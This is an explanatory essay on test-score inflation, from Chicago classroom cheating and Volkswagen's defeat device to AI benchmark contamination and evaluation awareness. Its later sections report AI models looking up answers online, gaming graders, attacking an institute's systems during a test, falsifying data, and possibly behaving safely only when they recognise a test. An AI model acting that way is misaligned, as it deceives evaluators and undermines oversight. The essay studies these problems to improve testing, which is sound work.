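Some teachers raised scores without teaching pupils anything. The best-known estimate of this practice comes from Chicago. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* describes the city's school district as the first large urban one to hold schools and pupils comprehensively accountable. In 1996 the city stopped promoting pupils automatically, and those with low scores could be made to repeat a year.

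In a 2003 study, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's answer sheets for two signs of cheating by teachers or other staff. One was a class's scores jumping in one year and falling back the next, as they would if the pupils hadn't learnt what their scores implied. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils in one room giving an identical block of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Jacob and Levitt counted classrooms with both signs, and estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of primary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common when the incentives grew even slightly stronger.

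In 2002, Chicago retested pupils in more than a hundred classrooms under outside supervision, which made it possible to check whether suspicious answers indicated cheating. Scores in classes with suspicious answers fell by more than a year's worth of progress. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept nearly all of those gains, so the method could distinguish good teaching from cheating. The estimate covers only fairly blatant cases, because a teacher who corrected a few scattered answers would not have stood out.

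In New York, teachers marked their own schools' high school exit exams. In the Stanford University article *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*, Andrews (2016) reports that graders raised the scores of 40 per cent of the pupils who had just missed a passing mark. The state made major reforms after researchers exposed this. Some of these teachers probably just wanted to help a pupil graduate. An AI developer that runs a required safety test on its own model is in a similar position, especially if the model scores one point below the pass mark.

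### Real gains on the test that didn't count

Schools may still have gained something from the pressure. In 2011 the economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob used NAEP scores to estimate the effect of No Child Left Behind. Some states already punished or rewarded schools for their results before 2002, so the law changed relatively little there. Dee and Jacob measured how far scores departed from their earlier trends once the law was in force, and compared these states with the others.

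By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' average maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. That is close to the 0.25 that Klein and colleagues cite for the effect of small classes on third-grade reading in a Tennessee experiment. Eighth-grade maths also improved, mainly among pupils from groups that had been doing badly. Dee and Jacob found no improvement in fourth-grade reading.

Schools had little reason to coach pupils for NAEP, so these gains are more convincing than the exam results that fell behind in Wales after it stopped publishing league tables. Schwartz describes one way the gains could have happened. When a primary school in Utah came close to missing its target, its district hired tutors, consultants and stronger administrators. A teacher who returned there in 2009 after years away said she had learned from the new support how to collect data and adjust her lessons.

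A dispute in 2026 concerned what happened when the pressure eased. The Obama administration began to exempt states from parts of the law in 2011, and Congress replaced it in 2015. Scores in third to eighth grade began to falter in 2013, years before the pandemic. The Harvard economist Thomas Kane, a co-author of the report that documented this decline, compared the change in policy to "turning off the smoke alarm". But Kane also told Schwartz that it is harder to show that accountability mattered when scores fell than when they rose. Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research notes in *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026) that the researchers do not draw a direct causal link between the policy change and the decline, and that teenagers' use of social media rose sharply at about the same time. The timing alone does not show how much either change contributed to the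 decline.

### How large the gap is now

State tests still show more progress than NAEP. In *Two Watches* (2026), Sean Reardon, Andrew Ho and Jie Min examined 628 cases between 2009 and 2024 in which a state's own test and NAEP covered the same subject and grade over the same two years. On average, state test scores rose 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores, roughly half the gap earlier researchers found in the 1990s and early 2000s. Between 2022 and 2024, state test scores improved slightly on average, while NAEP scores barely improved.

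The three researchers don't attribute the whole difference to inflation, since state tests may also match local teaching more closely. The figures are too irregular to show that the gap has shrunk because schools are under less pressure. The gap was about 0.07 between 2009 and 2011, when No Child Left Behind was still in full force, and 0.01 in the following two years.

They also found that the audit test, NAEP, is imprecise. It typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and more than half of the variation between states in its two-year changes is sampling noise. NAEP can reveal inflation across many states together, but two years of results are weak evidence of inflation in any one state. The state tests are biased but still contain useful information. When Reardon and colleagues combined both tests and corrected for the average gap between them, the typical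 error in estimating a state's true NAEP trend fell from 0.047 standard deviations to 0.027.

### Audit questions inside the test

Koretz proposed a way to check the schools that a separate audit test doesn't reach. Test writers would put unfamiliar questions, called audit items, into the high-stakes test itself. Koretz calls the result a self-monitoring assessment.

The test writers would first study old papers for recurring features, such as a particular skill, type of diagram or way of wording the question. Then they would write audit items that test the same part of the curriculum without those features. If the ordinary question always shows a rectangle on squared paper, the audit item might describe a room in words and ask how much carpet it needs. Pupils would answer both kinds in one sitting without knowing which was which, so they would have no reason to try less hard on the audit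 items.

A low score on the audit items is weak evidence of inflation by itself, because unfamiliar questions may simply be harder. The evidence comes from comparing schools, or from following the same schools over time. Suppose pupils at two schools get 80 per cent of the ordinary questions right, but pupils at the first get 75 per cent of the audit items right and pupils at the second get only 60 per cent. The second school's ordinary score is probably more inflated. The test writers would have to keep replacing the audit items, because teachers would soon learn to prepare pupils for any that were reused.

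Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) ran the first three trials of audit items within high-stakes tests, using maths tests in three grades. They chose a setting where researchers had already documented score inflation, to see whether the items would detect it. According to *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, the items worked as expected in many cases, even though the conditions of the trials made inflation much harder to detect. The method can therefore detect inflation, but these trials do not show that it is precise enough to correct an individual school's score.

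## Public AI benchmarks and training on the test

Researchers usually post a benchmark's questions online, often with the answers, so that others can repeat their results. Developers train their models on text collected from the internet, so they can train a model on a benchmark without anyone at the company noticing.

### How a test gets into a model

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data, whether or not anyone put them there on purpose. It often happens through scraping, when a program copies billions of web pages and some of them contain benchmark questions. Developers then keep the pages that an automatic classifier rates as high quality, which can make the problem worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on building English-French language models, tested this by mixing benchmark questions into a large collection of web text and comparing how several classifiers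 ranked them. The classifiers that picked the most useful training text also tended to rank the benchmark questions near the top. If a developer used one of these classifiers to keep only the top 5 per cent of documents, a leaked question would be about 20 times as likely to turn up in training.

A developer can also deliberately train on the test questions, since they are usually free to download. A less blatant method is to collect or generate thousands of similar questions and train on those.

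Tuning choices can also leak information from the test into the model, even if no test item enters the training data. A developer can train several versions on different mixtures of text, score each one on the benchmark and keep the best. According to *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training mixtures through extensive trials of this sort. Hidden test items can leak information this way too, if a developer can submit one version after another and see each score.

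Finally, a model with internet access can look up the answers while it is taking the test.

### Canary strings and filters

A canary string is a made-up sequence of characters that a benchmark's publisher puts in the files containing the test items. Because the string appears nowhere else, a developer can search the training data for it and remove any page that contains it. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on those files.

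*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has a 28-character canary. Its publishers put the string in their public files and in every item of an unpublished set. To check a model, they search its output for the string, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. Because a model may reproduce the string imperfectly, they then count how many single-character changes would turn each stretch of output of the same length into the string. If a model produces the string although its developer never had the public files, the publishers conclude that the unpublished items have leaked, but they have to take the developer's word that it never had those files.

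Canary strings work only if developers look for them, and anyone who copies a question onto a forum without the string removes the protection.

Filters compare the text itself. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words that a training document shared with a test, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for matching stretches of 50 characters. Both catch copies but miss paraphrases. If someone changes a question about a train leaving at three to one about a bus leaving at noon but keeps the same arithmetic, the two versions may not share even five words in a row.

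Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how often training data contains close equivalents of test items. They studied Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data, and searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1 per cent of the data from the first stage. A program found the training examples closest in meaning to each test item. A language model then judged whether learning to solve each example would be enough to solve the item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one training example judged sufficient, as did 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks.

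The researchers then ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. The best single filter removed 6.5 per cent of them. All the filters together removed 10.9 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP ones. The MBPP figure is low partly because the exercises are so ordinary. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which thousands of programmers have written for their own reasons. Exact copies had also got through. One Olmo training set contained at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error, which outsiders could find only because the data was public.

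Developers can filter training data by meaning, at least on a small scale. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Checking all of a frontier model's training data this way would take far more computing. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end processors just to prepare their sample for searching, and they lacked the resources to include the rest of the first-stage data.

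When the training data is secret, outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's answers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by having one copy of a model pass questions to another copy, which answered them. In the control, the first copy passed on each question as fully as it could. In the other conditions, one or more copies each passed on a version with parts deleted, wording changed and irrelevant material added. Damaged questions should be harder, but several models did better on them. Song and colleagues think the fragments together triggered a memory of the original question. Alternatively, several damaged versions may sometimes preserve more of a question than the control's single imperfect relay. The test also used only 100 questions, so it is suggestive at best.

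### What a perfect score can hide

Suppose a required safety test has 500 public items drawn from a domain of 10,000 situations, and a model behaves safely in 80 per cent of both. If the developer trains the model on the 500 correct answers and it learns nothing else, its score rises to 100 per cent. It now behaves safely in all 500 tested situations and in 80 per cent of the other 9,500, which makes 8,100 out of 10,000, or 81 per cent. So 19 of the 20 points gained are score inflation. This is only slightly less inflation than in the earlier example with 200 items, so making a public test longer barely helps.

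Now suppose the training also taught the model something general, which fixed half of the 1,900 failures in situations the developer never saw. The true pass rate would be 90.5 per cent, and the public score would still be 100. A tester could tell the two models apart by testing both on 500 new situations drawn from the same domain. The model that had only memorised would pass about 80 per cent, and the one that had learnt something general would pass about 90.

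### A fresh copy of a maths test

The best-known check of this kind involved GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024, the top models answered more than 95 per cent of its test questions correctly. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from AI. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

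A new version of a public test is useful only if it is as hard as the original. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new problem, they picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

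Models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families had a gap between the two scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But Phi-2, which scored 6 per cent lower on the new problems, still solved more than half of them, and the frontier models of the time had almost no gap.

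The developers of those frontier models may have cleaned their data better, or the models may have been able to solve the problems without having memorized them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

These losses are much smaller than the 19 points in the worked example. That is good news about maths, but it may not carry over to safety. A model that is good enough at arithmetic doesn't need memorised answers, but skill at chemistry won't necessarily keep a model from explaining how to make a poison.

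### Practice on the same kind of question

Practising school maths problems in general would help on both the old and the new set, so GSM1k couldn't detect that advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for it in 56 open models. They compared models released before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the main training data. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

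The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance. When the researchers gave the extra training only to older models, those models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than copies without it. These gains were similar to the newer models' original lead.

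Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come from skill at multiple-choice tests. Newer models did no better than older ones on ARC and HellaSwag, which are not usually scored by asking the model to pick from a list of options. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain that change, since the questions were the same.

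Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training a model for the kind of task a benchmark tests as misconduct, and they doubt that anyone can prevent it. They propose giving every model the same training for the task before comparing them. This works for ranking open models, but a safety regulator would need permission to retrain each company's model, and would then be testing a version that no customer uses.

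### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified is a real bug from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and its fix must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and chose 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

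OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from release notes for a later version of the software.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to produce details of the description and the repair, including line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it didn't measure how many points this added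 to their scores.

OpenAI also found that the benchmark was faulty. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and 59.4 per cent had serious flaws, such as hidden tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks without having seen the answers, the highest score possible without seeing them would be about 84 per cent, and the best reported score was already 80.9. Near that limit, a model that has memorised the original repair has an advantage over one that writes an equally good repair of its own.

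OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were also broken. A law that made SWE-bench Verified the required test in August 2024 would have needed changing after 18 months.

### Looking up the answers

Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre, described in late 2025 how CAISI had searched its old test records for cheating by models. An AI tool reviewed the records, and people checked the cases of successful cheating it found. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where a model gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it passes the automatic scoring without doing the task.

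NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes models that found answers online during tests. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles from past human competitions, and each puzzle hides a secret piece of text. GPT-5 found the text in online write-ups three times, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 downloaded newer versions of the software that already contained the bug fix. A model can look up answers even if the benchmark is newer than the model, so keeping test questions out of the training data doesn't prevent this kind of cheating.

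The highest rate of cheating was on a partly private benchmark that asks models to exploit specific software flaws. GPT-4o was supposed to use one such flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted that as success. Cheating produced 4.8 per cent of the recorded results on this benchmark, compared with 0.3 per cent or less for each kind of cheating on the other two. These are minimum figures, and NIST notes that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. In a dangerous-capability test, successful cheating creates a false alarm because it makes the model look more skilled at the intended attack than it is.

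Looking up answers can affect scores more than CAISI's rates suggest. NIST also reports that the company Scale AI caught models searching for benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

Newer models cheat too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it had checked tried to cheat in hacking tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. In one test, which a set-up error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate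 of attempted cheating at 14.1 per cent. That rate can't be compared with CAISI's figure, which counts only successes.

A tester can cut off internet access during a test and read the test records afterwards. AISI reads them by hand for every capability result it publishes, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating remains in those results. NIST suggests publishers could share solutions only on request. None of these measures would remove answers a model had already learnt in training.

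### Public safety benchmarks

Most of these measurements come from maths and programming, where answers are easy to check. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 per cent test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, often with fixed prompts. Only two benchmarks test for dangers that nobody had foreseen. A fixed list of known risks is the easiest kind of test to train on, and Yu and colleagues' concerns include contamination and the gaming of scores.

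In 79 per cent of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a proportion of passes and failures. Such a score doesn't reflect how often each danger comes up. One older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones. Hateful requests were more common in a collection of real conversations, and after adjusting for this, Yu and colleagues estimated that the model would let through about seven times as many hateful requests as requests about self-harm. A developer working towards a pass mark on refusals would have no particular reason to deal with the common requests first.

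A safety score can also rise without any safety work. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate with models' general abilities. A developer could therefore present a general improvement in a model as progress on safety.

Writing new benchmarks has not stopped tests from losing their usefulness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which could barely separate the best models from one another. This was true of 54.5 per cent of benchmarks more than five years old, but also of 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old.

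Safety benchmarks rarely get the upkeep they need. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop them. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. That developer said a prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone, and gives each new set of prompts an expiry date. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. New data was expensive, and some of them did not know whether anyone was using their work.

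The interviewees who worked in industry didn't rely on published benchmarks for their safety decisions. They used internal tests, records of real use and red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave. Five people recruited largely through the researchers' contacts can't represent the whole field, but their reasons for neglecting benchmarks are relevant to a common mandated test. Such a test would at least have known users and probably a budget, but it would still need new questions.

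### How a model differs from a pupil

Models can reproduce whole passages of code they saw in training, as the SWE-bench experiment showed, but their memory isn't perfect. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers put benchmark questions into the training data four times and found that the effect on scores shrank as the total amount of training grew. A question scraped by accident may therefore have little effect on a model trained on trillions of other words. A model deliberately trained on the test at the end of the process has less time to forget it.

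Preparation also takes far less time for a developer than for the English primary schools that gave up hours of lessons to it every week. The main experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues in fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model on a small set of examples) took two to three hours each on eight processors. A developer does this once, whereas schools have to coach each new class. Because it takes so little time, it need not crowd out other safety work the way revision crowded out art and history, though staff may still neglect dangers that the test leaves out.

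An inflated grade misleads employers about one pupil, but an inflated score for an AI model can affect millions of people, because the company can run copies of the model for all of them, each with the same hidden weaknesses. A real improvement also reaches all of those people, which makes honest safety training unusually valuable.

### Is training on the test simply safety training?

A developer might argue that training a model to refuse the dangerous requests in the test makes it safer, which is the purpose of the law. On this view, if the test is broad enough, a model can't learn it without learning to be safe. Exam boards in England defended teaching to a good test in a similar way. Whether the developer is right depends on how far the training carries over to situations outside the test.

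Researchers already use public safety tests for safety training. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), they paired each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with a disguised version, such as the same request inside a role-play. They trained the model to refuse the disguised request as it would refuse the plain one, then tested it on 100 other HarmBench requests in the same format. Testing on separate requests guards against memorised answers, but it can't show whether the model has learnt to resist disguises in general or only those typical of this benchmark.

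Spiesberger and colleagues examined that difference with reasoning and programming tests. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of each benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, accuracy rose from 66 per cent to 88 per cent on the half used in training and 87 per cent on the unseen half. On the control, a set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at 28 per cent. The model seems to have become good at MuSR without getting better at detective work. However, the control is weak, because guessing would score about 24 per cent and the puzzles may have been too hard.

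If this result holds, scores on hidden tests can also be inflated. The score on the unseen half of MuSR rose by 21 points. The American pupils had shown the same pattern when they did equally well on a parallel form of their test but worse on one with a different design. This can happen without deliberate coaching. When the researchers mixed reworded MuSR items into ordinary training data, at roughly the rate they had estimated for natural duplicates, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained on clean data.

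The programming results give the developer's argument more support. Training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised accuracy by 16.6 points on those items but by only 2.4 on the rest. Training on reworded versions raised it by 8.7 points on the same items and 7.2 on the rest, and raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55 to 67 per cent. The varied wording seems to have helped the model apply what it learned to other problems. On the logic puzzles, reworded versions made little difference or lowered the score.

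The argument for training on the test is partly right, because training on varied examples of a danger can teach a model something general, and a developer who does this deserves credit. But the argument is a poor defence of training on the exact items of a fixed public list. The experiments measured reasoning and programming, not refusals, which might generalise better or worse.

Spiesberger and colleagues raise the further objection to their own work that a developer could try to train on every common task, and then it might not matter in practice that each piece of learning is narrow. This is a reasonable hope for ordinary use, but it is less reassuring for safety because an attacker chooses what to ask. In the worked example, the model that had memorised 500 answers still fails in 19 per cent of situations. Someone who tries ten situations at random has an 88 per cent chance of finding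 at least one failure, compared with 89 per cent before the training. For the better model, which fixed half of the unseen failures, the chance is 63 per cent.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report a related control benchmark alongside each main one, and choose a control on which the model already does much better than guessing. If the main score rises and the control score doesn't, the model has probably learnt the test. A regulator that required one common test would have to choose the control itself and keep it private, because developers could train on a public control as easily as on the main test.

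## Tests that the tested system recognises: diesel cars and AI models

Keeping the questions secret helps little if the tested system can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently until the test is over. For years, Volkswagen sold cars that did this. AI models can now often recognise a test too, and researchers disagree about how much this changes their behaviour.

### How Volkswagen's diesels passed

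To approve a new car, testers put its wheels on rollers in a laboratory. A driver follows a set pattern of speeds, called a driving cycle, while instruments collect the exhaust. The European cycle of the time lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres, and anyone could look up the required speed at each second. A fixed cycle lets a regulator compare cars fairly, but it also means the cars' engineers know exactly what a test looks like.

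As the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its brands Audi and Porsche installed software in certain diesels that detected an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the controls worked less well, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. American law bans such software as a "defeat device".

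The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how clean modern diesels were on American roads. The researchers weren't looking for fraud when they exposed the cars. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) measured the exhaust of three diesels with portable equipment carried in the car. They drove set routes in California, and took one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested on the rollers at a state laboratory.

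*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the other 5 to 20 times. Both had met the standard when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so it was possible for a diesel car to meet the limit there.

These measurements showed that the laboratory result didn't hold on the road, but not why. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second engine calibration, intended to run only during certification tests. By then the regulators had made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation,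 and a regulator without the power to withhold approval might not have got one.

### The gap that grew without a defeat device

The gap between official and actual fuel use also grew, and this did not require illegal software. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) compared official carbon dioxide figures with emissions in daily use, drawing on about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries. New cars emitted about 8 per cent more than their official figure in 2001 and 39 per cent more in 2017. The same gap applies to fuel, because a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns.

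In an earlier update, the ICCT (2016) put the gap at 9 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2015, and calculated that less than half of the improvement on paper had happened on the road. As a rough example, suppose the average official figure falls from 170 grams per kilometre to 120, which is close to what happened in Europe over those years. Adding the gap for each year gives about 185 grams on the road at the start and 170 at the end, so the official figure has improved by 50 grams and the real one by about 15.

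Some of the reasons for the gap are innocent. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the causes, lists side winds, rain and hills, which the laboratory test leaves out. Wind and hills didn't increase after 2001, so these conditions explain why a gap existed better than why it grew. The review also found that leeway in the test procedure contributed. According to Just Auto, the ICCT's explanation included technologies that save more fuel in the test than on the road. A system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test where the car is stationary for much of the time than on a motorway.

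This seems a closer precedent for most AI developers than the Volkswagen fraud. Engineers worked on what improved test results, most of them within the rules, and the official figures overstated the progress for 15 years.

Many diesels from makers other than Volkswagen also passed laboratory tests but exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. By one estimate, summarised by the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, light diesel vehicles that had passed in the laboratory emitted on average 2.3 times the limit in real use. The same research attributed about 11,400 deaths in the European Union in 2015 to excess emissions from diesels of all sizes. A later ICCT review of European diesels built before road testing began found "suspicious" emissions in 77 to 100 per cent of the tests and vehicle averages it examined. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading doesn't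 prove that a maker meant to cheat. European law allowed makers to reduce emission controls in some conditions to protect the engine, and many relied on that exception.

### Taking the test onto the road

In 2017 the European Union added a drive on public roads to its test for air pollutants, using portable equipment like that used in California. The rules set broad limits on conditions such as temperature and speed but no second-by-second pattern, so software has much less to recognise. Some of the people drafting these rules had already supplied road data for an ICCT (2014) study of 15 diesels over 97 trips. At first the new test let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, which shows how far the industry was from meeting that limit on the road. Roadside measurements have since shown much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the new test.

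Europe kept testing fuel use and carbon dioxide in the laboratory but replaced the driving cycle with a more realistic one. The ICCT expected this to cut the gap roughly in half. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) also quoted the ICCT's Peter Mock, who warned that the new procedure had new loopholes and that the gap could grow again without road tests and a legal limit on its size.

New cars in the EU have also had to record their own fuel use since 2021. The first results, which the European Commission published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars burned about a fifth more fuel than their official figures, roughly as the ICCT had predicted. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on petrol, emitted about three and a half times their official figure, which was based on the assumption that owners would charge them far more often than they do. A more realistic driving cycle couldn't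 have revealed this, because the mistake was about how people use the car.

### How to find out whether a model knows

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation.

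Asking a model if it is being tested measures whether it can recognise a test when prompted. It doesn't show whether the model would have considered the possibility without being asked, and the answer may not be honest.

Testers can instead check the reasoning that many models write before they answer, usually by having a second model read it. In *'I think you're testing me'* (2025), Nolan reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Most cases are vaguer, so the measured rate of recognition depends on the scoring guide. The guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", and comments about being in a simulation. A stricter guide would produce a lower rate from the same text, which makes percentages from different reports hard to compare. A model may also recognise a test without writing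 about it.

The third method measures the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's internal activity for both prompts and averaged the differences across the pairs. This gave them a probe, a simple formula that scores any new prompt by how far it moves the activity in the "evaluator" direction. They tested the probe on real conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark, using six models whose internals anyone can inspect. At the best layer of each model, its accuracy at telling the two apart was above 0.7 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5.

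The same models hardly ever mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the honesty questions. The probe's scores for how test-like each prompt was didn't reliably predict when a model mentioned being tested, and the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19.

The probe may only have picked up that benchmark questions read differently from ordinary chat, so its result doesn't establish that the models recognised the tests without saying so. Choosing the best layer also makes the probe look more accurate, since at several layers it did worse than guessing. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed the activity of four of the models in the "evaluator" direction, those models talked about being tested more often, so the direction is somehow related to awareness. An outside tester would need access to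 a model's internals to do any of this, and companies rarely give it for their best models.

### Better behaviour and more suspicion

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, tried to train two models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that the user would want (Schoen et al., *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). They trained the models to reason from written rules against such behaviour before acting, then tested them in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

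But the trained models also identified the situation as a test more often in their reasoning. To find out whether this affected behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning and let the model continue. The model acted covertly less often when the altered reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when it described the situation as real. The researchers couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

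A model could in principle produce the whole improvement just by recognising more of the tests. Suppose it acts covertly in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 35 per cent of the tests, the measured rate will be 13 per cent. If it later recognises 98 per cent of them, the rate will fall to 0.4 per cent, though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. That would be an enormous increase in recognition, so the training probably did some real good, but the score alone can't show how much.

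Other research has found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested barely changed how they behaved. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, and that a model can have one without the others. The effect probably depends on the model and the test. A regulator therefore can't correct a safety score by subtracting the rate at which a model recognises tests.

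### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Apollo tested it for three days in six simulated settings. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. At the next level down, the rate was 41.1 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Astra rarely misbehaved. In one task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Apollo believed these low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time.

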